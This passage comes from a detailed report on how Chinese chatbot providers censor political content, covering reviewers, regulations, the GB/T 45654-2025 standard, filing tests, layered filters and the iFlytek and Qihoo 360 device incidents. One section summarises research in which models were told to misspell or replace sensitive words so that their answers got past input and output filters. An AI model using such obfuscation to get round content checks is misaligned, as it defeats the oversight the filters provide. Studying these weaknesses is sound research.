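Reviewers earn much less than their managers. The most common pay range in the 2025 advertisements was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Most posts required little more than a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and the ability to follow detailed guidelines. Some employers also asked for "political acumen", and one sought a reviewer who could read Tibetan or Uyghur.

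The largest count of such jobs comes from *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025), a study published by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom. It reports more than 1.7 million advertisements for work involving censorship between 2015 and 2022, and over 3,000 staffing firms that supplied censors to other companies. Counting only the advertisements that its software identified with high confidence gives about 560,000. Both figures count advertisements rather than workers, and one advertisement can cover several vacancies or repeat an earlier one.

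The study found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had significantly affected the hiring of censors. But its data end in 2022, before Chinese companies launched their chatbots and began using large language models widely for moderation. The advertisements from 2025 show that companies were still hiring reviewers, but a sample of 100 is too small to show whether demand had fallen.

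Software does most of the sorting. Baidu sells a review platform that separates high-risk items from the rest and sends satire, coded speech and other difficult cases to human reviewers. Baidu claims that the platform records every decision, that staff recheck a sample, and that the results are used to train its models further.

Reviewers can correct only the filter mistakes they are shown. The search-engine censor said that keyword filters had already removed much of the material, so "we content moderators can't see that stuff". These moderators can find forbidden content that the filter missed, but not harmless content that it blocked by mistake. Other companies apparently show their reviewers both, since some job advertisements from 2025 ask applicants to report false alarms as well as misses.

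ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, translated an interview from October 2024 with a young content moderator at a major internet platform. The moderator both denied and admitted feeling guilty about the work, and defended it as a way to earn a living.

These figures and accounts concern people who review posts, videos and search results. For chatbots, the Qihoo 360 case shows that at least one company had staff read conversations and update its keywords, and the standard requires providers to employ monitoring staff. The workload, pay and outsourcing of chatbot reviewers can only be inferred from the older platforms. Companies such as Baidu and ByteDance run both kinds of service and may use the same teams for both, but there is no public confirmation.

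### A sensitive event overnight

Suppose that police beat protesters in a Chinese city one evening and videos spread overnight. The developer trained the model before this happened, so its weights contain nothing about it. The immediate risk for the provider is that the chatbot will find reports through web search and summarise them. Providers don't publish their procedures for such events, so the times and order below are illustrative.

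| Time | Who acts | Layer | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 p.m. | Nobody yet | Existing filters | Older rules about police and protests block some questions, while the chatbot answers others from search results |
| 1 a.m. | Policy staff | Keyword library | Add the city's name in combination with "police" and "protest" to the filters for questions, search results and answers |
| 2 a.m. | Policy staff and engineers | Search and prepared replies | Limit searches about the event to approved sites and write a standard reply |
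| 9 a.m. | Monitoring staff | Keyword library and accounts | Read a sample of the night's chats, report new nicknames and false alarms to policy staff, and suspend repeat offenders |
| Following weeks | Policy staff, then annotators | Test questions and training data | Write questions about the event, then label acceptable and unacceptable answers, with a second person approving each label |
| Next model version | Developers | Weights | Train the model on the labels and test it again |

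The changes at 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. cannot recall answers that users have already read. They can also block harmless questions, such as a resident's request for the city police's phone number. Monitoring staff would find this mistake in the morning only if they could see blocked questions or someone complained.

Censorship of the August 2025 protests in Jiangyou followed a similar pattern. The microblogging site Weibo was refusing searches about the incident by 5 August, and later that month China Media Project found that several chatbots blocked questions about it. The internet regulator was probably involved, because a government emergency plan from earlier that year had put it in charge of coordinating the response to "information security emergencies".

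The DeepSeek model in the test dated from May, so its training could not have covered the protests. Its service still deleted an answer about them. Policy staff may have added the city's name to a filter, or an older rule about police and protests may have triggered the deletion. It is also unclear whether staff wrote Baidu's prepared reply for these protests. The reply rejected the claim that police had beaten people by saying that police maintain order and protect the public. That wording would suit any city, so staff could have written it long before August.

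Internet users soon began writing "soy sauce" (jiàngyóu) instead of the city's name, which sounds almost the same. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the "soy sauce bullying incident", but Ernie and Kimi recognized the reference and gave some information. A rule against "soy sauce" alone would also block recipes, so policy staff would have to learn of the pun and write a rule that pairs "soy sauce" with a word such as "bullying".

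The chatbots also differed on an older case, in which a driver deliberately hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang province that April. Most had no information about it, but Kimi gave a detailed answer that drew on WeChat articles no longer available online.

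## What Chinese rules demand of the model and of the service

Chinese rules require chatbot providers to control both what the model writes and what the service delivers. Two binding regulations, from 2022 and 2023, set general duties, such as reviewing answers and removing illegal ones. A national standard adds numerical requirements, such as the share of answers that must be free of certain risks. Providers must also submit a chatbot to the authorities for testing before launching it to the public.

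### Two binding regulations

China's central government issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. Article 23 includes "question-and-answer dialogues" in its definition of deep synthesis, so the Provisions cover chatbots as well as the face-swapping and voice imitation for which the technology is best known.

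Under Article 10, providers must review users' inputs and the system's outputs, with software or by hand. They must keep a library of features that identify illegal and harmful content (a keyword library would be one form) and store the related logs. When they find such content, they must deal with it, report it to the authorities and take action against the user, from a warning to closing the account. Under Article 9, they must also verify users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card, so they can generally link an account to a person.

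Article 10 does not specify when the review takes place, so a filter that holds an answer back, a filter that deletes it from the screen, and an employee who reads it the next day could all count as review.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued them on 10 July 2023, after publishing a draft for comment in April, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023). They took effect on 15 August.

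Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) lists forbidden content, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, harm to the nation's image, pornography and false information. The Chinese text prohibits generating such content, but the English translation omits the verb "generate". Read literally, the Chinese rule is broken even if a filter blocks an answer before the user sees it, because the model has already generated it.

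Article 14 is more practical and sets out what a provider must do when it discovers illegal content:

- It must promptly stop generating or transmitting the content, or remove it. In a chatbot, this means an output block or response deletion.
- It must correct the problem through measures such as further training, which changes the weights.
- It must report the content to the authorities.

Deleting a forbidden answer with a filter therefore meets only part of the duty. The article sets no deadline beyond "promptly" and gives retraining as one example of a permitted correction.

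Article 9 makes a chatbot provider responsible for the model's text as the producer of that content, whereas a social media company hosts posts that other people wrote. Article 22 also counts companies that offer their service through an API as providers.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, but it very likely covers a chatbot that discusses current affairs with millions of people.

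### The numbers in the national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a group that includes subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical advice.

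The table compares the main requirements with those of an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released it in February 2024.

| Applies to | Requirement | Clause in GB/T 45654-2025 | Clause in TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reject any source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | 4.1.1 | 5.1 a |
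| Model | Qualified rate of at least 90% on native output | 5.2 a | 9.3 |
| Model | Refuse at least 95% of the questions that must be refused | B.2.2.2.2 d | 9.4 b |
| Model | Refuse at most 5% of the questions that must be answered | B.2.2.2.2 d | 9.4 c |
| Service | Check user input by means such as keywords and classification models | 6.5 a | 7 g |
| Service | Suspend users who persist | 6.5 a (provider sets the number of violations) | 7 g (three in a row or five in a day) |
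| Tools | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | B.1.1 | 8.1 |
| Tools | At least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly | B.1.2 | 8.2 |
| Tools | At least 500 questions to refuse and 500 to answer, updated monthly | B.1.3 | 8.3 |
| Tools | Classification models that cover all 31 risks | B.1.4 | 8.4 |

### Tests of the model

The 90 percent requirement applies to what the model writes before any other part of the service processes it. SAMR and SAC define model-generated content as the model's direct, original output, so a provider can't reach 90 percent by using an output filter to delete bad answers. System prompts are harder to classify because they shape the answer while the model is writing it, and a provider could argue that the result is still original output.

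An appendix to the Chinese text, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会, 2025), sets out the test procedure. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the provider's test bank and have people judge the answers. They draw another 1,000 or more and judge those answers with keywords, classification models or similar software. At least 90 percent of the model's answers in each sample must be acceptable.

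The result depends heavily on the questions, which the provider compiles. The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. A bank of 2,000 questions could therefore include only 400 on the eight risks under "socialist core values". A model that gave forbidden answers to half of those 400, and to no other questions, would still have a qualified rate of 90 percent across the whole bank.

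Clause 5.2 requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Assessors test this with at least 300 questions from each of two further banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. If they use exactly 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first bank and at most 15 from the second.

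Under these two limits, a model would fail if it refused every question, including ordinary ones, or answered every question, including the extreme ones. A developer also cannot train the model to avoid Chinese politics altogether, because the questions it must answer include some on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs".

The model therefore has to discuss these subjects without harming the "national image" or triggering any of the other listed risks. The safest way is to answer along official lines. The standard doesn't mention trained slants, but they help a model pass its tests, because a slanted answer isn't a refusal and a Chinese assessor wouldn't consider it forbidden content.

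It is less clear whether a filter's block would count as a refusal. The definition of native output applies to "model-generated content", a term the refusal clause doesn't use. But the clause is in the chapter on the model, and the test measures how often "the model" refuses, so the more natural reading is that assessors should leave the filters out.

The requirements for training data are stricter than those for answers. Developers must filter all training data before using it. When they check a sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, 96 percent must be free of illegal or unhealthy content. When they check a larger sample with software, the threshold is 98 percent.

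### Checks on the service

The requirements for filters are much looser. Clause 6.5 requires the provider to check user input but lists keywords and classification models only as examples, so a service could comply with just one of them. Assessors look in the technical documents for a detection mechanism and confirm that the provider has published its rules for suspending users. They don't have to measure how many forbidden questions the filter misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

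A provider can therefore run a very strict input filter without failing any numerical test. If assessors measure refusals on the model alone, a question that the keyword library would have blocked counts as answered, even though no user could get an answer.

The standard explicitly requires an output filter only for models installed on a user's device, not for chatbots that run on the provider's servers. For hosted services, the two regulations require providers to review generated results and to stop or remove illegal content. A provider could also use an output filter, as the large Chinese services do, to meet the standard's general requirement to deal promptly with safety problems.

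The keyword library requirement is also looser than its 10,000-keyword minimum suggests. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, which adds up to 2,500. The provider can choose the subjects of the other 7,500. The standard lists the library among the preparations for an assessment, where its uses include checking training data and test answers. Clause 6.5 sets no minimum number of keywords for the filter on users' questions. A provider would probably use one library for all these purposes, but the standard does not require this.

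### What changed from the 2024 document

The 2025 standard uses almost the same numbers as TC260's 2024 document but imposes them less firmly. In the 2024 document, the thresholds for refusals were requirements ("shall"), and the sizes of the keyword library and question banks were recommendations ("should"). In the standard, both appear in an appendix of reference methods. The 90 percent qualified rate is the only figure for the model's answers that remains in the main text.

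The duty to answer ordinary questions also moved. In 2024 it was in the chapter on services to users, so it applied to the chatbot as a whole. The blocks that Ablove and colleagues recorded for "Who is the leader of China?" are hard to reconcile with the 2024 wording, because the question is neither extreme nor an attempt to obtain illegal content. The standard puts the same duty in its chapter on the model, so a block imposed outside the model is less clearly a violation.

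The standard dropped several other provisions:

- The 2024 document banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules.
- It required providers to check what users entered in every conversation, in order to "guide the model to generate positive content".
- It allowed a company to build a service on another company's foundation model only if the authorities had that model on file.

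The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every type of output, such as text and images. A provider that had tested its model only in Chinese would have to add English questions if it offered the chatbot in English.

### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T marks a national standard as recommended, so a company doesn't break the law simply by departing from it. Both appendices, one listing the risks and the other the assessment methods, are for reference only. But the main text depends on them, because its clause on the qualified rate defines that rate by the 31 risks in one appendix and refers to the other for the test method.

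Companies that must file and pass an official review before launching a service have good reason to follow the standard, because the reviewers use it as a reference. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, and is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Interim Measures require services that fit the same description to undergo an assessment and file.

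The 2024 document made this link more directly. Providers had to assess themselves against its requirements when they filed, and submit a report signed by the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the overall assessment and its legal part. A company could use a different measure if it proved that the effect was the same, or explain how it planned to meet a requirement it had not yet met. The 2025 standard has neither provision, and a service passes each part of the assessment only if it meets all the non-optional results.

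Companies that must meet the standard helped to write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Qihoo. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national cybersecurity emergency response centre also took part. The companies' involvement may explain why many of the requirements resemble what the large companies already do.

Industry bodies publish further guidance. The Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC) issued *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), guidelines on generative AI services for minors that took effect on 1 December 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, helped draft them.

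### What a company has to file

"Filing" sounds like a notification, but a company can fail it. The city government of Guangzhou describes the procedure in a guide for local businesses, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the internet regulator and receives a form.
2. It assesses the service internally and prepares its documents and test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs technical safety tests. If the service fails, the company has to amend the documents or adjust the model, following the office's feedback, and apply again.
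4. The national regulator reviews the documents a second time and conducts its own technical review. A service that passes receives a filing number, which the regulator publishes. A service that fails has to start again.

The documents cover the training data, how the model works and the company's system for reviewing content. The company must also submit its safety assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for annotators, test questions and a list of the keywords it intercepts.

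The authorities receive this list, which the public never sees. Companies must still choose the words themselves, but officials can now compare different companies' choices. They could also use their feedback to ask companies to add missing words, although the guide gives no example of this.

Officials also receive access to the service's API and two kinds of test account, one with the company's moderation rules applied and one without. They can put the same question to both, which outside researchers can't do because they don't have both kinds of account. If the unmoderated account gives a forbidden answer and the moderated one blocks it, the filter works but the model needs more training. If both give the answer, the filter has failed too.

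The guide doesn't explain how officials use the accounts, so this purpose is likely but not documented. It also doesn't specify whether the account without moderation still has a system prompt. If that account has one, officials are testing the model together with its instructions.

A company that builds its service on a model already on file goes through a lighter procedure called registration. It doesn't need to submit a safety assessment, but it otherwise follows the same steps and submits the same kinds of material, including its own intercepted keywords and test questions. A small company that rents a filtered model from a large provider is therefore still responsible for its own filters.

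Providers must file their algorithms separately under older rules on recommendation systems. The filing is due within ten working days after the service starts and involves a self-assessment and a public description of how the algorithm works.

### How officials test

Press reports suggest the authorities have asked for much more than the minimum. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

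These figures are 10 to 35 times the minimums in the documents. The newspaper's anonymous sources may have described what regulators demanded of the largest companies, or companies may have prepared more than they needed, to be safe. Either way, a developer that prepared exactly 2,000 test questions could not count on passing.

Officials also question the models themselves. 80 Level's *China to Restrict AI Chatbots If They Aren't Socialist Enough*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes officials visiting companies' offices and asking their chatbots about subjects such as Xi Jinping's leadership, human rights and Taiwan. Companies can prepare for known subjects but can't be sure of the wording, so they gain less by filling their own test banks with easy questions.

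The review is most informative about the model the company submits. The standard requires companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but not after every filter change. Keyword lists can change many times a day, so a service may behave quite differently a few months after approval.

### Penalties and enforcement

Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection, and the Measures set no fines of their own. Where these laws don't provide a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Under the Provisions on deep synthesis, regulators that find a major security risk can also ask a provider to stop registering new users.

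Suspension may threaten a chatbot company more than a fine, because users can switch to a competitor within minutes. App stores also help enforce the rules. Article 13 of the Provisions requires them to check whether a service has completed its assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove it if it violates the rules.

A major app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China. It announced the removals on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, and told developers that their apps lacked the licences required for deep synthesis, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023). The developers lost access to users without any regulator having to prove that an app had produced a forbidden answer.

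The authorities also publicise campaigns against content. In December 2025, *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reported that the authorities had recently removed 960,000 items they considered illegal or harmful. That figure counts pieces of content, not penalties against companies.

These cases are weak evidence of what happens to a large, approved provider whose chatbot gives a forbidden answer. The app store removals concerned missing licences, and the campaign figure doesn't show whether a model, a filter or a user was at fault. Regulators may settle many problems without a public record by telling a company to change its filter or retrain its model.

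Regulators may also be unable to enforce the standard's more demanding requirements. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that they could in the introduction to an English translation of the standard, published in May 2026, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. A fresh set of test questions every month is a modest burden for Alibaba, but a full assessment after each important update could delay a release by weeks. Officials who insisted on it would be slowing down companies that the government wants to succeed.

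## Why require several layers: the arguments tested

Chinese rules give providers separate duties for the model and for the service, and meeting all of them produces several layers of censorship. This doesn't show that regulators wanted the layers to back each other up. The national standard doesn't explain why it regulates both, so the arguments for regulating both come from outside researchers or have to be inferred from the rules.

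### Separate duties that add up

The SAMR and SAC standard requires providers to back up data, models and tools so that the service can continue when something breaks, a purpose unrelated to censorship. It covers content in separate chapters on training data, the model and the service. Its introduction cites new cybersecurity risks and an urgent need for "safety baselines", but these reasons are so general that they would justify almost any requirement.

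Assessors judge each part separately, so a good filter can't make up for a model that fails its tests. Providers therefore need both kinds of control, whether or not the regulator sees one as a backup for the other.

The duties also have different purposes. The standard ties the check on users' input to a rule for suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal content. Training a model to refuse doesn't identify the users who keep asking. The input check is partly meant to police users, so the provider would need it even if the model never made a mistake.

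### A ban with no permitted error rate

Ablove and colleagues argue that providers need external filters because training is unreliable. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The law bans certain content, and the authorities enforce the ban strictly.
2. A model chooses its words partly at random, and users can talk it out of its refusals.
3. Some forbidden answers will therefore get through, however carefully the developer trains the model.
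4. A filter outside the model can stop them.

They infer this from how models behave and do not cite an official explanation.

The evidence for the second step is good, although models differ. In early 2024 Yu found that models from Alibaba and Baichuan occasionally gave opposite answers when she repeated a political question in a new chat. DeepSeek's answers were more consistent and followed the Party line both on its own site and on Hugging Face. Yu thinks DeepSeek's safety training may be one reason, since the company had 20 people writing test cases and varying how they asked each question.

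A provider can also turn off most of the randomness in a model's output, so that it nearly always answers the same question the same way. Training alone still isn't enough, because users can reword their questions and nobody can test every wording.

The fourth step is weaker, because filters make mistakes too. Suppose a service produces ten million answers a day and one in 10,000 is forbidden. A filter that catches 90 percent of those 1,000 forbidden answers still lets 100 through every day. If the law allowed no errors, adding more imperfect filters would not be enough either. The argument therefore supports the claim that a filter reduces violations, but not the claim that it makes a service compliant.

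Regulators seem to tolerate some errors. The standard lets a model pass with forbidden content in up to 10 percent of its test answers, and the Interim Measures set out what a provider must do when it finds such content. If the authorities mainly want errors to be rare and quickly corrected, it matters how fast a company can change each layer.

### Changing a list and changing a model

When a subject becomes forbidden overnight, a company can add a keyword within minutes but needs weeks to train and test a new version of its model.

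Suppose users ask 500 questions an hour about a protest. If staff block a keyword after two hours, the chatbot will have answered 1,000 of them. If the company instead takes four weeks to retrain the model, the chatbot will have answered 336,000. The real number would be lower because interest in the protest would fade well before then, but retraining would still finish after most people had asked their questions.

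The standard's timetable is consistent with this argument, since it calls for weekly keyword updates but sets no interval for retraining. But a company that did only this minimum would still be exposed for days after an overnight event.

Besides updating keyword lists, a company can quickly edit the system prompt or limit web searches to approved sites. Limiting searches would remove the chatbot's main source on events after its training, but it would not stop the chatbot from translating a news report that a user pasted in. A system prompt could cover that case, but the model might not follow it every time. A keyword filter would catch the pasted report whenever it contained the listed words.

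Speed explains why a provider would add a filter to a trained model, but not why it would train the model if it already had a filter. The argument for training is that a model, like a classifier, isn't limited to listed words. Without training, staff would add many keywords only after a user had found that they were missing from the list.

### What an official can read

Officials who supervise a chatbot company may want to know what it blocks. At five seconds per entry, they could read a list of 10,000 keywords in about 14 hours, but they can't find out what a model will refuse by reading its billions of weights. This gives them a reason to want a keyword list, and the filing procedure requires companies to submit one.

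A list also makes it easier to check that a company has followed an instruction. Officials who tell a company to block a name can look for it in the list, but if they tell the company to make its model stop discussing a person, they have to ask the model many questions. They would need about 300 acceptable answers in a row to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the model's answers were forbidden (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the result would apply only to questions like the ones they had asked.

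However, under the standard, assessors measure how often the model fails, not how often the filter does. If they found 100 forbidden answers to 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so they can estimate the model's failure rate well without understanding its weights. But reading a keyword list doesn't tell them how many forbidden questions get past it.

The standard also accepts classification models for checking input, and these are as hard to read as the chatbot's own model. If readable rules had been the main aim, the standard would probably have required keywords for this check. Readability explains the list in the filing documents better than it explains the use of several layers.

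### Filters that companies already had

The layers may owe more to habit than to design. Large Chinese internet companies had keyword filters, classifiers and review teams before they had chatbots, and they were already liable for what appeared on their platforms. Connecting these systems to a chatbot was probably cheap. If a company left them out and the chatbot gave a forbidden answer, managers would have to explain why they had not used a safeguard they already owned.

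The older methods that Ablove and colleagues found in the chatbots fit this explanation. They also mention two websites that the authorities reportedly ordered to close in July 2023 for offering generative AI without meeting legal requirements. A company that could be closed for lacking a safeguard has reason to keep any safeguard an inspector might ask about, even if it doesn't work well.

Moonshot AI is hard to reconcile with this argument. The company was founded in 2023 and had no old filters to reuse, but in the 2025 traffic study its chatbot Kimi blocked more attempts than the chatbots of Alibaba and ByteDance, two companies with years of filtering experience. Moonshot could have bought filters or hired people who had run them elsewhere. The habit would then belong to the industry rather than to any one company, and that explanation is harder to test.

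Even if companies kept their filters out of habit, the filters may still be useful. A keyword list written for a search engine can block a banned name in a chatbot. But if a company bases two filters on the same old list, both will tend to miss the same things.

### What a second filter adds

A model that just reaches the 90 percent pass mark gives 100 forbidden answers to 1,000 test questions. Suppose a filter catches 90 of these, and the company adds a second filter that would also catch 90 of the 100 on its own. The benefit of the second filter depends on how many of the remaining ten it catches.

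| How the filters' mistakes overlap | Caught by the second filter, of the ten the first missed | Forbidden answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 1 |
| Partly the same | 5 | 5 |
| Exactly the same | 0 | 10 |

The second filter is equally accurate on the original 100 answers in all three rows, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference. The company would have to test it on answers that the first filter missed.

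The first filter may also do worse than expected, because the forbidden answers that reach it are the ones training failed to prevent. If an indirect question led the model to give a forbidden answer, that answer may also be indirect and harder for a filter to recognise. A filter that caught only 60 percent of these answers would leave 40 instead of ten.

Ablove and colleagues showed how one weakness can defeat several layers. They took the 197 questions that had triggered output blocks and told the models to replace sensitive words in their answers or, where that wasn't possible, to misspell every word. They also disguised words in the questions, and eventually got a relevant answer past the filters for every question. Both the input and output filters depended on how words were written, and the models followed the instructions instead of refusing.

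Filters' accidental mistakes may overlap less than the gaps the researchers were looking for. But layers can also share political blind spots. In VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024), Eric Liu of China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship, describes a model trained on Maoist websites that China does not block. Such a model would condemn the market reforms of Mao's successor Deng Xiaoping, contrary to the official line. If a company's annotators and keyword lists mainly targeted liberal critics, both could miss this.

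A company therefore gains more from combining different kinds of filter, such as a keyword list and a classification model, than from running the same kind twice.

### What the layers cost users

Each layer also stops some harmless questions. If a trained model, an input filter and an output filter each wrongly stop 2 percent of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 5.9 percent (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059). If they all stop the same questions, the total remains 2 percent. Layers that make independent mistakes therefore catch more forbidden content together, but they also stop more harmless questions.

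When forbidden answers are rare, adding a second filter blocks many harmless exchanges for each extra forbidden answer it catches. Suppose a million questions would produce 1,000 forbidden answers, and a filter catches 90 percent of these and wrongly stops 2 percent of everything else. A second, independent filter with the same rates would catch another 90 forbidden answers but also stop about 19,600 more harmless exchanges, or roughly 218 for each extra forbidden answer caught. A company that feared being shut down might accept this, particularly if its competitors' filters were just as strict.

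The standard's 5 percent limit on refusing ordinary questions could restrain companies, but only if external blocks count toward it. In the example with three layers, assessors who put 300 harmless questions to the model alone would see about six refusals, below the limit of 15. If they asked the same questions through the finished service, about 18 would be refused or blocked, which is over the limit.

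The limit more naturally applies to the model alone. In the standard's test for copyright problems, SAMR and SAC tell assessors to enter test questions through the service's interface and check the responses. They could have described the refusal test the same way but didn't, which supports this reading. Still, the standard doesn't explicitly exclude external blocks, and an assessor using the ordinary app might count a filter's apology message as a refusal.

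If external blocks don't count toward the refusal limit, a company can meet it by moving some refusals from the model to the filters. A model that refused exactly 5 percent of harmless questions would pass. If two independent filters each wrongly blocked 2 percent of the harmless questions that reached them, the service would reject about 8.8 percent of harmless questions overall.

### The iFlytek study tablet

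In October 2023 a parent complained that a study tablet from the Chinese AI company iFlytek had shown a child an essay calling Mao "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". Reuters could not verify the complaint (*Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*), but iFlytek's shares fell 10 percent that day.

It is unclear who or what wrote the essay. VOA, citing Chinese media, reported that the tablet had generated it. China Media Project's *China's AI Hallucination Challenge* (2024) blamed iFlytek's language model, Spark. But iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that a supplier had provided the text for a trial, according to a Chinese report cited by Reuters.

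If Liu was right, the failure was in the checks on material from suppliers, and training the model could not have prevented it. Tongzhou Old Cat (2023), in *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day*, reports that customer service told the parent the essay had already passed a review. If this second-hand account is accurate, the company had a review layer and it failed. If the model wrote the essay instead, both its training and any output filter on the tablet failed.

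In either case, a filter could have checked the essay just before the child saw it. A keyword rule against Mao's name would have blocked much ordinary history homework. A rule blocking his name together with "narrow-minded" would have worked only if someone had thought of that insult in advance. A classification model that recognised criticism of Mao would have been more likely to catch the essay.

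iFlytek chose a similar solution. Tongzhou Old Cat reports that Liu said the company had quickly added its large model's content review to the tablet. The company also punished the supplier and some of its own staff. Many parents remained dissatisfied and wanted more effective measures, according to Feng, in *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*.

### The 360 children's watch

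In August 2024 a girl asked her smartwatch, made by Qihoo 360, whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world. The watch answered that they had small eyes and big faces, and that the stupid ones were the stupidest in the world. It also said Westerners had invented all high technology. The company's shares fell 3.69 percent the next day, according to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”*.

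The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said the watch used technology from May 2022 and had taken the answer from public websites. The watch had said the answer came "from 360 search", which supports his account. China Media Project is sceptical because the company advertised the watch with an "AI voice support function". But a voice assistant can read out a web page, so the advertisement is weak evidence that a model wrote the answer.

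Qihoo 360 had presented its own keyword filter when it launched its language model in June 2023. Either the older watch wasn't connected to this filter, or the filter missed the answer. An input filter would hardly have helped, because the girl's question was harmless. The answer named no leader or banned event, so an ordinary list of political keywords could easily have missed it. A rule blocking any text that contains both "Chinese" and "stupid" would have caught it, but would also have blocked many harmless texts. A classification model trained to recognise ethnic discrimination would probably have done better.

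Zhou said the company had removed the harmful text and was upgrading the watch to an AI version. A trained model might not have repeated the insults, but it could have generated new ones. Zhou acknowledged that even the latest AI sometimes produces nonsense. China Media Project reports that an anonymous expert told the Beijing News it was "difficult to do exhaustive prevention and control".

Other children's devices may have failed as the watch did. OECD's *Chinese Children’s AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024) lists similar failures and reports that the makers, including Xiaomi and Little Genius, blamed outside data or unofficial software. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details.

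If iFlytek and Qihoo 360 described the causes correctly, both cases suggest a practical reason for an output filter: it can check text from suppliers and websites, while training affects only what the model writes. This reason has little to do with models being unpredictable. Both companies later helped draft the national standard, which explicitly requires such a filter for models installed on a user's device. But the standard applies to generative AI, so it might not cover a watch that only read out web pages.

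## What an open-weight release keeps and what it leaves behind

An open-weight download leaves out the provider's filters and keeps only the censorship trained into the weights. The amount of this censorship varies greatly between models, even models from the same company.

### What the download contains

Developers normally publish the weights with a few small files that people need to use them. The tokenizer splits text into the tokens the model takes as input, and the chat template puts the user's messages in the format used in training. A licence sets out what users may do with the files.

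| Part of the service | In a typical download? | Effect on political answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Contain the trained refusals and slants |
| Tokenizer | Yes | Splits text but blocks nothing |
| Chat template | Yes | Formats the conversation and may add a default system prompt |
| Licence | Yes | Can forbid uses but doesn't change what the model writes |
| System prompt of the official chatbot | Usually not | Can tell the model to avoid a subject |
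| Keyword library and classification models | No | Block questions and answers |
| Search engine and its filter | No | Determine which pages the model reads |
| Monitoring and policy staff | No | Review chats and update the filters |

Some developers also publish guard models, such as Qwen3Guard, but anyone who downloads a chatbot's model has to install the guard separately.

The same weights can behave differently with another template, system prompt or numerical format, so a fair test has to copy the developer's setup. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested an open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers, and it followed the company's recommended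 settings. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that the copy worked properly.

### The claim that only the app censors

Censorship can remain when someone runs a Chinese model's weights at home, contrary to the common claim that it is only in the app. The best-studied example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Newer models have overtaken it, but none has had its weights tested on as many political questions.

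*R1dacted* derives 96 categories of sensitive subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. It collects questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and adds others written by GPT-4o. It then discards every question that any of three reference models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B) flagged as harmful, puts the rest to R1, and keeps the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored.

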